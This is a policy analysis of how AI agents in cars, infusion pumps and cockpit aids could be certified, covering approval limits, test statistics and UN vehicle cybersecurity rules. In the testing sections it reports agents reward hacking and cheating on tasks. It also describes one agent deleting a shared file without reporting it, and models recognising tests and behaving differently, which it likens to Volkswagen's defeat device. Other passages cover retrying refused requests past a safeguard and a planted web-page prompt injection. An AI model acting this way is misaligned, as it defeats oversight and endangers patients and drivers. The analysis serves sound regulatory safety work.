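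| Who checks | A technical service, for the approval authority | A notified body in the EU, the FDA in the US | EASA or another aviation authority |
| If the limit fails in service | A separate system brings the car to a controlled stop | The pump keeps the last confirmed rate and sounds an alarm | The aid withdraws the suggestion and alerts the crew |
| If the product fails the test | No type approval | No certificate or marketing authorisation | No design approval |

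Rules of thumb from office software can be unsafe in these products. IMDA advises that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. That works for company files, but a driver may be entitled to switch off lane-keeping at full speed, so the rule would allow the agent to do it too. The car needs a limit on the agent's authority based on what could go wrong.

IMDA also advises denying actions by default when the approval system fails, and NIST, NSA and CISA want a way to terminate an agent's activity quickly. Refusing a payment leaves the money where it was, but a car that refuses every command keeps moving, and a pump that stops delivering a drug that supports blood pressure may kill the patient. The requirement therefore has to define a safe state for each product and how the product reaches it. For some drugs, even keeping the last confirmed rate would be wrong,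 so the pump's maker would have to set the response for each drug.

### Why approval fails at speed

A car travelling at 130 km/h covers about 36 metres a second. Suppose its agent detects an obstacle 100 metres ahead, and hard braking on a dry road slows the car by 8 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, or about 82 metres. That leaves about 18 metres, which the car covers in half a second, for the agent to start braking.

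If the agent first asks the driver for approval, and the driver takes two seconds to read the request and press a button, the car travels 72 metres before it starts to brake. It then hits the obstacle at more than 100 km/h. The answer would have to come at least a second and a half sooner, but a clearer message or a better-trained driver might save only a few tenths of a second.

A requirement for the pump should limit how often the agent may ask a nurse to approve a change. If a ward has 20 pumps and each asks every ten minutes, the nurses receive 120 requests an hour, or one every 30 seconds. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests develop "consent fatigue" and approve them without thinking. The delay in answering a single request is a smaller problem, because a pump running at 6 millilitres an hour delivers only 0.3 millilitres in the three minutes a nurse might take to respond.

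In the cockpit, approval works if the suggestion arrives early enough for the crew to check it. An airliner cruising at 850 km/h covers about 70 kilometres in five minutes, so a crew that spends five minutes checking a diversion may already have passed the nearest airport. The limit in the table is therefore a lead time.

IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, decides which IT requests its support agent may handle alone. Dayos scores each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests by itself, such as password resets. An engineer must approve its work on another 30%, and it does not handle the most dangerous 10%. In a car, the most dangerous actions are often the ones that leave no time for review. A carmaker could not exclude those actions as Dayos does, because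 an automated driving function has to perform them.

The alternative to approving each action is to approve the limits in advance. In IMDA's example, the human resources director at Terminal 3, a data privacy company, authorises the payroll agent before each monthly run, specifying which records it can use and the most it can pay out. Secure hardware then blocks and logs anything outside those terms. NIST's post mentions a similar idea, in which a user approves an agent's "flight plan" before it starts.

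For a car, the assessor approves the limits at certification, and the driver accepts them by switching the function on. Software separate from the agent checks every manoeuvre against the limits within milliseconds. The driver can still take over, but the safety argument cannot depend on the driver doing so within half a second. The maker and the authorities can later check the logs to see what the agent requested and what the software rejected.

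The same approach would reduce the number of requests from the pumps. A doctor could prescribe a range of flow rates, and the agent would need a nurse's confirmation only to set a rate outside it. This relaxes the rule in the table, so the maker would need evidence that every rate in the range is safe for the patients concerned.

IMDA acknowledges that some risks are hard to express as fixed limits, and that a safeguard that itself uses an AI model may work better for them. A minimum gap of two seconds is a simple rule, but the software can enforce it only if the car's sensors have recognised the other vehicle, and that recognition usually relies on machine learning. The assessor can inspect the rule, but has to measure how often the recognition fails. A requirement that covers only the rule would leave out recognition, which is more likely to fail.

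### Legal routes for adopting a requirement

There are four main routes for adopting a converted requirement in the EU.

| Route | Speed | Legal force | Ease of revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy it into law | Years | Binding on every maker | Hard; needs another legislative procedure |
| Cite a standard | Often years, but a finished standard can be cited sooner | Voluntary, with a presumption of compliance for makers that follow it | Moderate; needs a new edition and a new citation |
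| Delegated act | About one to two years | Binding, within the limits of the law that grants the power | Moderate; Parliament and the Council can object each time |
| Regulator guidance | Weeks to months | Not binding, but shows what evidence the regulator will accept | Easy |

Guidance can change quickly. Singapore launched its framework on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). By 20 May, IMDA had used comments from more than 60 companies to produce version 1.5, and it updated that version 16 days later. A law that cited the May text would have been out of date by early June. Guidance can also be slow, as NIST's identity project shows.

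Turning guidance into requirements quickly matters less if makers can ignore the requirements, as carmakers can until vehicle law adopts them. Medical device and aviation regulators have more discretion to judge whether a maker's evidence is sufficient, so makers have more reason to follow their guidance. A maker may choose another method, but then has to persuade the regulator that it works equally well.

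A statute is the strongest route, but also the hardest to correct. If legislators wrote a two-second gap into law and tests later showed that three seconds was necessary in rain, cars could legally keep driving with an unsafe gap until Parliament and the Council passed an amendment.

A delegated act avoids most of that procedure, but the Commission can adopt one only if a law gives it the power, and under the EU treaties the act cannot change the essential elements of that law. Standards can contain far more technical detail than statutes or delegated acts, and engineers from the sector help write them. However, the European standards for the AI Act are late, and manufacturers do not have to follow them.

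The text of the permissions clause should probably be divided among the routes. A delegated act could require that an agent be unable to carry out listed actions outside approved limits, since that duty is unlikely to change. A standard could specify the gaps, lead times and test methods. The regulator's guidance could give worked examples and cover new kinds of tools as they appear. Makers would have a binding duty from the start, and engineers could correct a number in the standard without amending the law.

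### Where conversions go wrong

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to an organisation and does not prove that its products are safe. According to iTeh Standards, the rules for the auditors who issue it, ISO/IEC 42006, cover matters such as audit planning, audit time and recertification. A company could hold the certificate while selling a pump whose agent sometimes exceeds the dose limit, if it followed its procedures for finding and correcting such faults. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* states that the standard focuses on organisational practices, whereas the AI Act targets individual systems and product safety.

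The standard's European edition may add to the confusion. iTeh Standards lists a 2026 version with the European-standard prefix "EN", but this gives no presumption of compliance with the AI Act unless the standard is cited in the Official Journal. An assessor needs test results for the pump, but a process certificate is still useful evidence, particularly for a product that will change after approval, because it gives some reason to trust how the company will handle the changes.

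Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the US federal government has adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The *Key Practices* therefore refer to "SI agents", but define them in nearly the same words that NIST used for AI agents in January. A European reader could easily assume that the document is about far more advanced technology and set it aside.

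"Incident" is a more dangerous example. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed and that breaches the operator's controls. They count an attacker's hidden commands as instructions, so if the pump's agent gives an overdose because it obeyed text an attacker planted in a patient's notes, that is not a control incident. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, so the same overdose would count if it seriously harmed the patient. An agent that bypassed the nurse's confirmation without hurting anyone would have caused a control incident but not a serious incident. A maker that built its reporting system on only one definition would miss cases under the other, so each requirement should state which definition it uses.

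Duplicated requirements cost money and can make a product less safe. A security team might require the nurse to authorise the agent's access to the pump, while a safety team requires the nurse to confirm the new dose. If each team writes its own requirement, the nurse gets two prompts for one change and learns to dismiss both. The maker can avoid this by writing a single requirement for one confirmation screen and recording every clause that the screen satisfies. The same method works for logs, which the AI Act, IMDA and NIST's identity work all cover.

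Much of the US guidance also leaves out physical hazards. NIST is preparing sets of security controls for single agents and groups of agents, to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents, with comments open until 18 December. The *Key Practices* come closest to addressing product safety, in a footnote that mentions agents "manipulating physical actuators in unauthorized ways".

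Even that footnote covers only unauthorised actions. Suppose the pump's agent has a valid identity, the right permissions and accurate data, but confuses milligrams with micrograms and proposes a thousand times the correct dose. The security controls could all work as designed, because there is no attacker and no breach of access rights. The prescribed maximum would stop the overdose, but a maker would learn that it is needed from the hazard analysis that medical device law already requires, not from the security guidance.

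## Testing an agent before approval

Many of the requirements in the previous section rely on tests, but an assessor learns less from testing an agent than from testing a brake. A brake that stops the car within the required distance will perform much the same in later tests, while an infusion pump's agent may propose a safe rate 500 times and then an overdose from identical data. The assessor can only estimate an upper limit on how often the agent fails, and that limit depends on the number of runs.

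### What a clean test proves

Suppose the agent fails in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, so one result doesn't affect another. The chance of a clean run is 1 − p, and the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. An assessor who wants 95% confidence finds the failure rate at which n clean runs would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

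p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n test runs without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate at about 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a bound of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs, or 2,995 by the exact formula.

A limit of one failure in 1,000 runs is a weak guarantee for a product sold in large numbers. If 100,000 cars each make one trip a day, it allows up to 100 failures a day. Stricter limits soon become impractical to test this way. Aviation uses a limit of about one in a billion for catastrophic failures, and *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that testing to that limit would take roughly three billion runs without a failure.

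Each failure raises the bound:

| Failures observed | 95% upper bound after n runs | Runs needed for a bound of one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 6,300 |

One failure in 3,000 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from one in 1,000 to about one in 630. The maker has to fix the number of runs in advance or use a statistical method that allows for repeated checks but needs somewhat more runs. Otherwise, it could keep adding runs until the bound looked good, which would give a bad agent extra chances to pass.

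The zero-failure rule also rejects many acceptable agents. An agent that fails on average once in 2,000 runs has half the failure rate the limit allows, yet it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 runs. An agent would need a failure rate of about one in 58,000 to have a 95% chance of passing. *CORE-RL* (2026), which studies the certification of AI control systems, likewise finds that the number of runs needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

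A third verdict besides pass and fail would help, and *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes "inconclusive". In its example, 50 runs are too few to tell whether an agent meets a required success rate of 85%, so the tester has to do more runs.

### When runs are related

The rule of three assumes independent runs, but test suites often repeat a small number of situations. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per situation and ρ measures how strongly results within a situation are correlated. If 3,000 runs consist of 120 situations repeated 25 times, and ρ is 0.1, they count as about 880 independent runs, and the bound weakens to roughly one in 290. If the situation alone determines the result, they count as only 120, and the bound is one in 40.

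Published results often leave out the information needed for this correction. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a developer's reported 0% may be rounded, and that repeated attempts at one task cannot replace independent trials. An assessor should ask how many runs, distinct situations and failures there were.

Shared memory can also let one run affect another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which agents could see a record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a cheat that had passed. Clearing the memory between runs would prevent this, but customers will use agents with memories. The assessor could instead start each run with a different, realistic set of notes in the agent's memory.

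Even independent runs cover only the conditions that the tester chose. Three thousand runs without a failure on dry roads give no upper bound on the failure rate in snow. When Kaur compared two public test sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real user queries, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries.

### Carrying results over to a new version

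A record of tests without failures counts only for the version of the agent that was tested. If the foundation model changes, the count restarts at zero unless the maker can show that the earlier results still apply.

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check which earlier test results still hold for a new version of an agent. The maker feeds the recorded inputs to the new version and compares its actions with the log, step by step. If the new version repeats every action in, for example, 2,700 of 3,000 recorded runs, the results of those runs stand. For each of the other 300, the maker restores the simulator to the point where the new version departed from the log and lets it continue from there.

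One test of the idea used an agent in a simulated computer system, where the proposed change was a stricter safeguard that refused risky actions and let the agent try again. A log of 7,200 runs contained no refusals, so it could not be used to determine whether either of two such safeguards was acceptable. Rerunning only the blocked cases from saved states led to the same decisions as full live tests, with half as many calls to the agent.

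The method requires that nothing else has changed and that the agent has no information about the change. For a new model, it also requires reproducible output. A manufacturer that rents access to the model may be unable to get this, because how the supplier batches requests can alter the results. If the new model acts differently in most runs, the log is of little use. The manufacturer needs to plan for the method before the first test, because it can't later recover states that it didn't record.

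If a maker corrects an agent after it fails a test, passing the same test again is weak evidence, because the maker has adjusted the agent to the situation that exposed the fault. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep some tests hidden from developers.

### How often agents cheat

An agent can satisfy a test while defeating the test's purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. This is more troubling than a random error. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures reward hacking in 20 models on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

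In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), scores ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scenarios covered 11 simulated environments, and the testers ran each variant five times. In one case, an agent asked to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

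The estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1%, for example, has a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The 0.8% figure is also not a failure rate for a car's assistant, which has different tools and tasks. But an assessor can use the spread of scores to judge roughly how much a switch of model could change an agent's conduct. Conduct could also change with a switch between models from the same supplier, since Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%.

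Cheating by agents during tests is hard to count. The UK AI Security Institute used an AI model to review agents' reasoning and actions in its cybersecurity tests. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the reviewing model may miss cases. All five models it tested cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. NIST had people confirm each case that its own review tool found, which removes false alarms but doesn't find cases the tool missed.

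*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids much of the difficulty by building shortcuts into its tasks and using software to detect automatically when an agent takes one. A test of the infusion pump could do the same by leaving the record of nurses' confirmations open to editing. Any confirmation that the test nurse did not enter would be proof of cheating.

Missed failures raise the upper bound that the rule of three gives. If the detection method catches only half of all failures, 3,000 apparently clean runs put the upper bound on the true failure rate at one in 500 instead of one in 1,000. An assessor can estimate the share of failures the method catches by running the same test on an agent with known faults.

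### Whether agents recognise tests

Newer models more often show signs of recognising evaluations, whether in their written reasoning, their answers to questions or their internal activity. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a comparison by AISI in which a newer model identified tests far more often than its predecessor when asked, but mentioned them less often without being asked. An agent's failure to mention a test is therefore poor evidence that it mistook the test for real use.

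It is less clear how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment, which it calls very tentative, where one model cheated much less when its instructions mentioned a test of behaviour, while its predecessor hardly changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that found little effect when models said they were being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Developers could help by publishing the size of the effect. Anthropic reports how often its models show that they recognise a test, but *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the company gives little indication of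 how their behaviour changes.

If an assessor can't rule out that an agent behaves differently under test, the 3,000 clean runs limit its failure rate only in situations that look like tests. More runs of the same kind would not extend that limit to other situations.

### The Volkswagen precedent

Vehicle regulators have dealt with a product that behaved differently when tested. From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose engine software detected the official emissions test. In that test, the car follows a fixed speed pattern on rollers, so its wheels turn while the steering wheel stays almost still. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of September 2015, the software identified the test from steering position, speed, running time and air pressure, and ran the emissions controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted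 amount of nitrogen oxides.

About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. European authorities had type-approved them, and the US agency had certified the American versions. Such software was already illegal in both places, but the laboratory test could not detect it. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads.

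The EU was already preparing on-road tests, and made them compulsory for new types of car from September 2017. The car carries instruments that measure its emissions while it drives for 90 to 120 minutes through towns, on rural roads and on motorways. The EU at first allowed nitrogen oxide emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, but later reduced this allowance. Carmakers must also disclose software strategies that alter the emissions controls.

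Checks now continue after sale. Makers and authorities test customers' cars that are up to five years old or have driven up to 100,000 kilometres. Regulation 2018/858 also requires each EU member state to carry out at least one check a year for every 40,000 new vehicles registered there. It lets the Commission fine makers up to €30,000 per non-compliant vehicle.

On-road tests would work less well for agents than they do for emissions. Volkswagen's cars exceeded the limit on most ordinary drives, so a few hours with one car could expose the problem. An agent that fails on one trip in 1,000 has a 98% chance of completing 20 test drives without a fault. Emissions testers also know what to measure and what the limit is, but an agent can misbehave in ways that nobody has thought to measure.

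The cause is also different, because Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately. Investigators could look for it in the code, and prosecutors could charge the people responsible. Training may lead an agent to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, so there may be no line of code to find and nothing for the maker to disclose. The cues that trigger this behavior are also harder to remove. A regulator can test a car on the road instead of on rollers, but an agent might respond to an invented patient's name or an unusually tidy medical record.

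In-service checks transfer better to these sectors, because there is no test for an agent to recognise in ordinary use. An authority could examine a random sample of logs from customers' products, subject to privacy rules. But it would get those logs only after the products were sold, and the assessor has to decide on approval before then.

### Choosing the evidence

| Method | What it contributes | Main weakness with an agent |
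|---|---|---|
| Scenario tests | Show how the real product handles chosen hazards | Too few runs to measure rare failures; the agent may recognise them |
| Simulation | Measures failure rates over thousands of runs | Errors in the simulator carry over into the result |
| Supervised trials | Show how the agent behaves with real users in real surroundings | The supervisor's intervention hides what would have happened |
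| Limits on permitted use | Keep the product within the conditions of the tests | The product has to detect when it leaves those conditions |
| Independent safeguard | Blocks listed actions, whatever the agent requests | Misses harms that its rules do not describe |

Scenario tests, such as the driving tests under UN Regulation 185 on automated driving, are the most familiar method. They suit hazards the maker already knows about. The maker can do the 3,000 runs in simulation, as long as it repeats some of the situations with the real product and gets similar results.

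Supervised trials are the best of the five at exposing hazards that nobody put into a scenario. But if a nurse rejects a proposed rate, the assessor cannot tell from the log whether the pump would have harmed the patient. The assessor should still count the rejected proposal as a failure of the agent, even though nobody was hurt in the trial.

Limiting an agent's use to the conditions it was tested in reduces the mismatch between testing and deployment. If the maker tested the car's agent only on dry motorways, the approval can restrict it to dry motorways. Such limits are harder to set for an agent that searches the web, because its surroundings include every page it might read. The maker could restrict that agent to a fixed library of documents.

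An independent safeguard reduces the number of test runs needed. Suppose the pump's agent requests an overdose in at most one run in 1,000, and separate software misses at most one such request in 1,000. If the two failures are unrelated, an overdose reaches the patient in at most one run in a million. Showing this by testing the whole pump would take three million clean runs. Testing the parts separately takes 3,000 clean runs of the agent and 3,000 forbidden requests sent straight to the safeguard, all of which it must block, although confidence in the combined figure falls to about 90%.

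The failures of the agent and the safeguard may well be related. If both read the prescribed maximum from the same record, one typing error defeats both, and multiplying their failure probabilities no longer gives the chance that both fail. The safeguard should have its own source of data where possible, and the assessor should look for faults that could affect both.

An agent may also get past a safeguard by trying repeatedly. If it can rephrase a refused request 100 times, and each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is almost 10%. The safeguard should limit retries, and the maker should test it both alone and with the agent.

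Some safeguards are simple enough to verify without sampling. The pump's rule compares a requested rate with a maximum and checks for a confirmation, so engineers can prove that the code blocks every forbidden combination. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* describes how to combine proof with sampling for larger programs. If a proof covers all inputs except a group that occurs less often than the permitted failure rate, the program needs no further test runs.

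For the worst hazards, the assessor can assume that the agent will eventually make the unsafe request and require the safeguard to meet the limit by itself. The calculation for these hazards then doesn't depend on the agent's failure rate or on whether the agent recognised the test. A new foundation model would not require restarting the tests for these hazards, as long as the safeguard and its data stay the same and the evidence for the safeguard covers any request an agent could make.

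This works only for harms that a rule can describe. The cockpit aid might suggest an airport that is open and within range but a poor choice because of developing weather. A safeguard based on range and opening hours would not block that suggestion, so approval would depend on sampled tests, trials with crews and limits on when crews may use the aid.

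## Vehicles: cybersecurity and software updates under UN Regulations 155 and 156

An agent's test results hold only for the version tested, but carmakers keep updating cars' software for years after sale. UN Regulation 155 addresses the risk of cyberattacks, and UN Regulation 156 addresses the risks of software updates. Neither mentions AI, but both require certification of how a carmaker handles change, which any approval of an agent would also have to cover.

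The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopts these regulations. Countries that apply a UN regulation accept each other's approvals under it, and the EU has made both regulations compulsory. They do not apply to cars sold in the United States.

### Certifying the maker, then the vehicle

Both regulations require a maker to hold a certificate of compliance for its management system before it can get approval for a vehicle type. An authority audits the system, which covers the maker's processes and responsibilities for cybersecurity or software updates, and if it passes, issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The maker then applies for approval of each vehicle type, and the authority or a technical service checks the documents and tests a sample vehicle.

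*Cyber Security and Software Updating*, published by the UK's vehicle approval authority, VCA, describes the approach of Regulations 155 and 156 as very different from that of conventional regulations. Each maker has to find its own risks and show that it controls them. A rule on brakes can set a maximum stopping distance, but these regulations set no maximum number of successful attacks or failed updates. VCA's assessors examine the company's management system and interview people who work there.

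If a maker's cybersecurity certificate under Regulation 155 expires or is withdrawn, the authority treats this as a change to every vehicle approval that depended on the certificate, and it may withdraw those approvals too. A maker whose software update certificate under Regulation 156 has expired cannot get new vehicle types approved, but its existing approvals remain valid.

### Regulation 155: from risk assessment to renewal

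UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires an "exhaustive" risk assessment for each vehicle type. The manufacturer must identify the vehicle's critical elements and examine how they interact with each other and with outside systems. It must also consider every threat listed in Annex 5 and any other relevant risk. The listed threats include staff who abuse their access, forged messages, infected USB sticks and owners tricked into loading malware.

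An attacker could hide instructions in a charging company's web page for the car assistant that searches the web for chargers, causing it to change a vehicle setting. Annex 5 doesn't name this attack, but it lists accepting information from an untrusted source, so the maker cannot ignore it. Verifying the sender, a common defence against false messages, does not help if somebody has planted harmful text on a genuine website. The regulation covers such cases by requiring the maker to find another protection when a listed one is not sufficient.

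The list may soon change. At its September 2026 meeting, the UN group that maintains both regulations invited members to consider a general refresh of Annex 5, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks and summarises vehicle regulation papers and publishes the group's minutes.

The manufacturer must test its protections before approval. The approval authority or technical service then tests a sample of them on a vehicle, focusing on the highest risks. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer skipped part of the risk assessment, left a risk without proportionate protection, tested too little or supplied too little information.

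The last of these grounds gives carmakers some leverage over suppliers. Only vehicle makers can obtain approval under Regulation 155, so the rules reach suppliers through contracts. VCA warns that security requirements may differ from one carmaker to another. Even when information is a trade secret, the carmaker or its supplier must give the authority enough, in confidence, to carry out its checks. Carmakers cannot use the AI Act to demand technical access from the company behind their foundation model. They can point out that a car may fail cybersecurity approval without that access, though this argument covers only information relevant to attacks.

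Regulation 155 is weaker on risks from companies that buy the vehicles. The UK pointed out in April 2026 that the operator of an automated fleet is a customer, not a supplier, and that the regulation does not define how vehicle makers should manage the risks an operator creates. In the UK's example, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, attackers break into an operator's systems and send unauthorised requests to its vehicles.

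After approval, the maker must monitor continually for attacks and weaknesses, including in cars already on the road. It must be able to use vehicle data and logs to detect attacks while respecting owners' and drivers' privacy. It must deal with any threat that needs a response "within a reasonable timeframe", a term the regulation doesn't define.

Under UN Regulation 155, the manufacturer must report the results of its cybersecurity monitoring to the approval authority or technical service at least once a year. The report must include information on new attacks and confirm that the manufacturer's protections still work. The authority can require the manufacturer to fix any that don't. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate for the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system.

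To renew the certificate, the maker must apply early enough for the authority to reassess the management system before the current certificate expires. A renewal lasts another three years. Between renewals, the maker must report any change that affects the certificate, and the authority can check the system at any time.

These duties cover a vehicle type until the last car of that type leaves the road, which could be decades after production ends. In May 2026 Germany asked its UN partners what legal basis such duties have once production stops, and what happens if the manufacturer goes out of business. The same problem would arise with an agent if the company that supplied its model went out of business or retired the model while the cars were still in use.

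Companies that convert finished vehicles, for example into ambulances or campers, have had trouble applying the regulation. In response, the World Forum's working party on automated and connected vehicles has adopted a new part of the interpretation document and a supplement that clarifies the regulation's scope. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27* records that both go to the World Forum in March 2027. Under an earlier draft of the guidance, adding an electronic system could count as a cyber-relevant modification. A conversion company that connected an AI assistant to a van's internal network would probably have to show that the original approval still held or seek a new one.

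### Regulation 156: following one update

Suppose a carmaker retrains the model that decides when to change lanes on a motorway, because drivers complain that the old version hesitates. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) requires it to have a process for each stage of the update:

1. The maker records the purpose of the update, the systems it may affect and which of those have type approval. It also looks for effects on connected systems.
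2. It assesses whether the update affects anything that an authority approved, and contacts the authority if necessary.
3. It verifies and validates the new software.
4. It identifies the cars that should receive the update and checks that their last known hardware and software are compatible with it.
5. It protects the package against tampering and makes sure that users can find out what the update is for, what it changes and how long it will take.
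6. The car installs the update only if it has enough power and meets any other preconditions. If installation could be unsafe on the move, the maker must ensure that nobody can drive the car until it finishes.
7. If installation fails, the car goes back to the old version or enters a safe state. The user can find out whether it worked.

The maker also keeps a record of the affected systems before and after the update.

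The second stage determines whether anybody outside the company examines the new model. The maker must check whether the update changes the documents the approval is based on, whether it adds or alters functions, and whether "test results no longer cover the vehicle after modification". It must notify the authority of any modification that affects the vehicle's technical performance or the required documentation. The authority can either accept that the existing approval still covers the car or ask for a new test report.

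| Outcome | When it applies | Who decides | Identification number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the change | The approved characteristics and test results still hold | The maker, or the authority if notified | Stays the same |
| Extend the approval | An approved characteristic changes, but the vehicle remains within its type | The authority, if necessary after new tests | Changes |
| Seek a new approval | The change takes the vehicle outside its approved type | The authority, on a new application | Changes |

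A manufacturer can release an update without telling the authority if it sees no effect on the approval. UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), the official Spanish edition, requires the authority to check such decisions periodically and allows it to do so by sampling. A small sample would miss most mistakes. If a manufacturer released 200 updates without notification and four of them should have gone to the authority, a random sample of ten would have about a 19% chance of including any of the four. An authority would do better to check the updates that replace a trained model.

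### The software identification number

The identification number in the table is the RX Software Identification Number, or RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of another UN regulation, so a car might have one RXSWIN for its steering, under Regulation 79, and another for its emergency braking, under Regulation 152. Each represents all the software relevant to approval under that regulation. An inspector can read the RXSWIN through the car's diagnostic port, or read the software versions if the car does not store the number.

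For each RXSWIN, the maker keeps a register of the relevant software versions, with checksums or similar data that show whether a file has changed. The authority can audit the register. The RXSWIN changes only when a modification leads to an extension of the approval or a new approval, so two cars with the same RXSWIN can run different software.

The original Regulation 156 let makers choose whether to use an RXSWIN. The 01 series of amendments, which the World Forum adopted in November 2025 by 42 votes to none, tightens this rule (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R156*). According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a 2026 interpretation paper, when a maker updates registered cars, every approval it assesses in the process needs an RXSWIN, unless the maker plans no updates for the approved system.

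The number is useful only if the regulations on steering, braking and other systems refer to it, and many do not yet. A 2026 proposal would add it to more than a dozen of them. It would also let a maker hold separate approvals for the software in new cars and in cars already on the road. The carmakers' association OICA doubted that this would add much and warned of circular references between regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026). The working party was still revising the proposal in September. Japan has asked whether authorities that did not grant an approval will be able to see the maker's register.

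The UN is also updating its guidance on applying Regulation 156. A 2025 amendment to the guidance links the regulation's requirements to ISO 24089, the international standard on software updates for road vehicles. A proposal submitted for the World Forum's June 2026 session would align the guidance with the 01 series. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance is not mandatory, so a maker can prove compliance in other ways.

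### Application dates and the models withdrawn in 2024

VCA lists these dates for the EU:

| Regulation and vehicles | New types | Existing types and new vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 155, ordinary production | 6 July 2022 | 7 July 2024 |
| 155, small series and special-purpose vehicles | 6 July 2024 | 7 July 2026 |
| 156, ordinary production | 6 July 2022 if the maker updates approved characteristics after registration; otherwise 7 July 2024 | 7 July 2026 for complete vehicles that receive such updates; 7 July 2029 for vehicles built in several stages |
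| 156, small series and special-purpose vehicles | 7 July 2024 | 7 July 2026; 7 July 2029 for vehicles built in several stages |

The July 2024 deadline for Regulation 155 had the most visible effect, because it applied to designs already on sale. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan and most versions of its 718 sports car in the EU that year, and Volkswagen ended production of the Transporter T6.1 van. Volkswagen had already dropped the Up, a small car, in 2023. Both companies cited the cybersecurity rules. The head of the Volkswagen brand said the Up would have needed a new electronic architecture, which would have cost too much. Porsche continued to sell the petrol Macan outside the EU.

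The regulation made some allowance for old designs. For approvals first issued before July 2024, a maker that could not have developed the car under a certified system could instead show that it had adequately considered cybersecurity during development. The maker could also replace a listed protection that was not technically feasible. The makers presumably decided that the cars' remaining sales would not pay for even this work.

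The withdrawals show that makers took the deadline seriously and that compliance can cost enough to end an ageing model, but not that the withdrawn cars were easy to attack or that their replacements are more secure. The AI Act will put less pressure on old designs because it exempts products already on sale at the start date, whereas Regulation 155 only gave existing types two more years than new ones.

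### Evidence on security and enforcement

In December 2024, Der Spiegel reported that data from about 800,000 of the Volkswagen group's electric cars, including many precise locations, had been accessible in poorly protected cloud storage. By then, Volkswagen had to meet Regulation 155 to sell new cars in the EU, and Annex 5 of the regulation lists both data loss in the cloud and accidental disclosure through administrative errors. The leak shows that an audited process can miss a basic mistake even when the regulation lists the risk, though one case is not enough to tell whether certification prevents other leaks.

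Audit findings would be better evidence, but Regulation 155 does not require anyone to publish the yearly reports that makers send to the authority or technical service. Authorities share approvals and their assessment criteria through a secure UN database. Outsiders therefore cannot use these records to work out how often authorities find serious faults, or whether some authorities are more lenient than others. The drafters evidently expected authorities to differ, because the regulation lets them comment on one another's criteria and provides a procedure for settling disputes.

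Germany reported in March 2026 that assessing a vehicle and enforcing the rules had been harder because one authority had issued the maker's certificate and another had approved the vehicle. It proposed that the same authority do both, and France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK later joined the proposal. Industry associations replied that a maker using several authorities would then need several approvals of the same management system. They preferred to let authorities agree to rely on each other's certificates. The UN group discussed the issue in September without reaching consensus.

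The German case shows that splitting the two approvals can cause problems, but not how often. An agent would make the split more serious, because the authority that approves a car needs to know how the maker tests retrained models. If another authority audited the management system, the approving authority may have only a certificate. The industry's proposal would let it request more information about the management system and refuse approval if it got too little. That would address much of the problem without duplicate audits.

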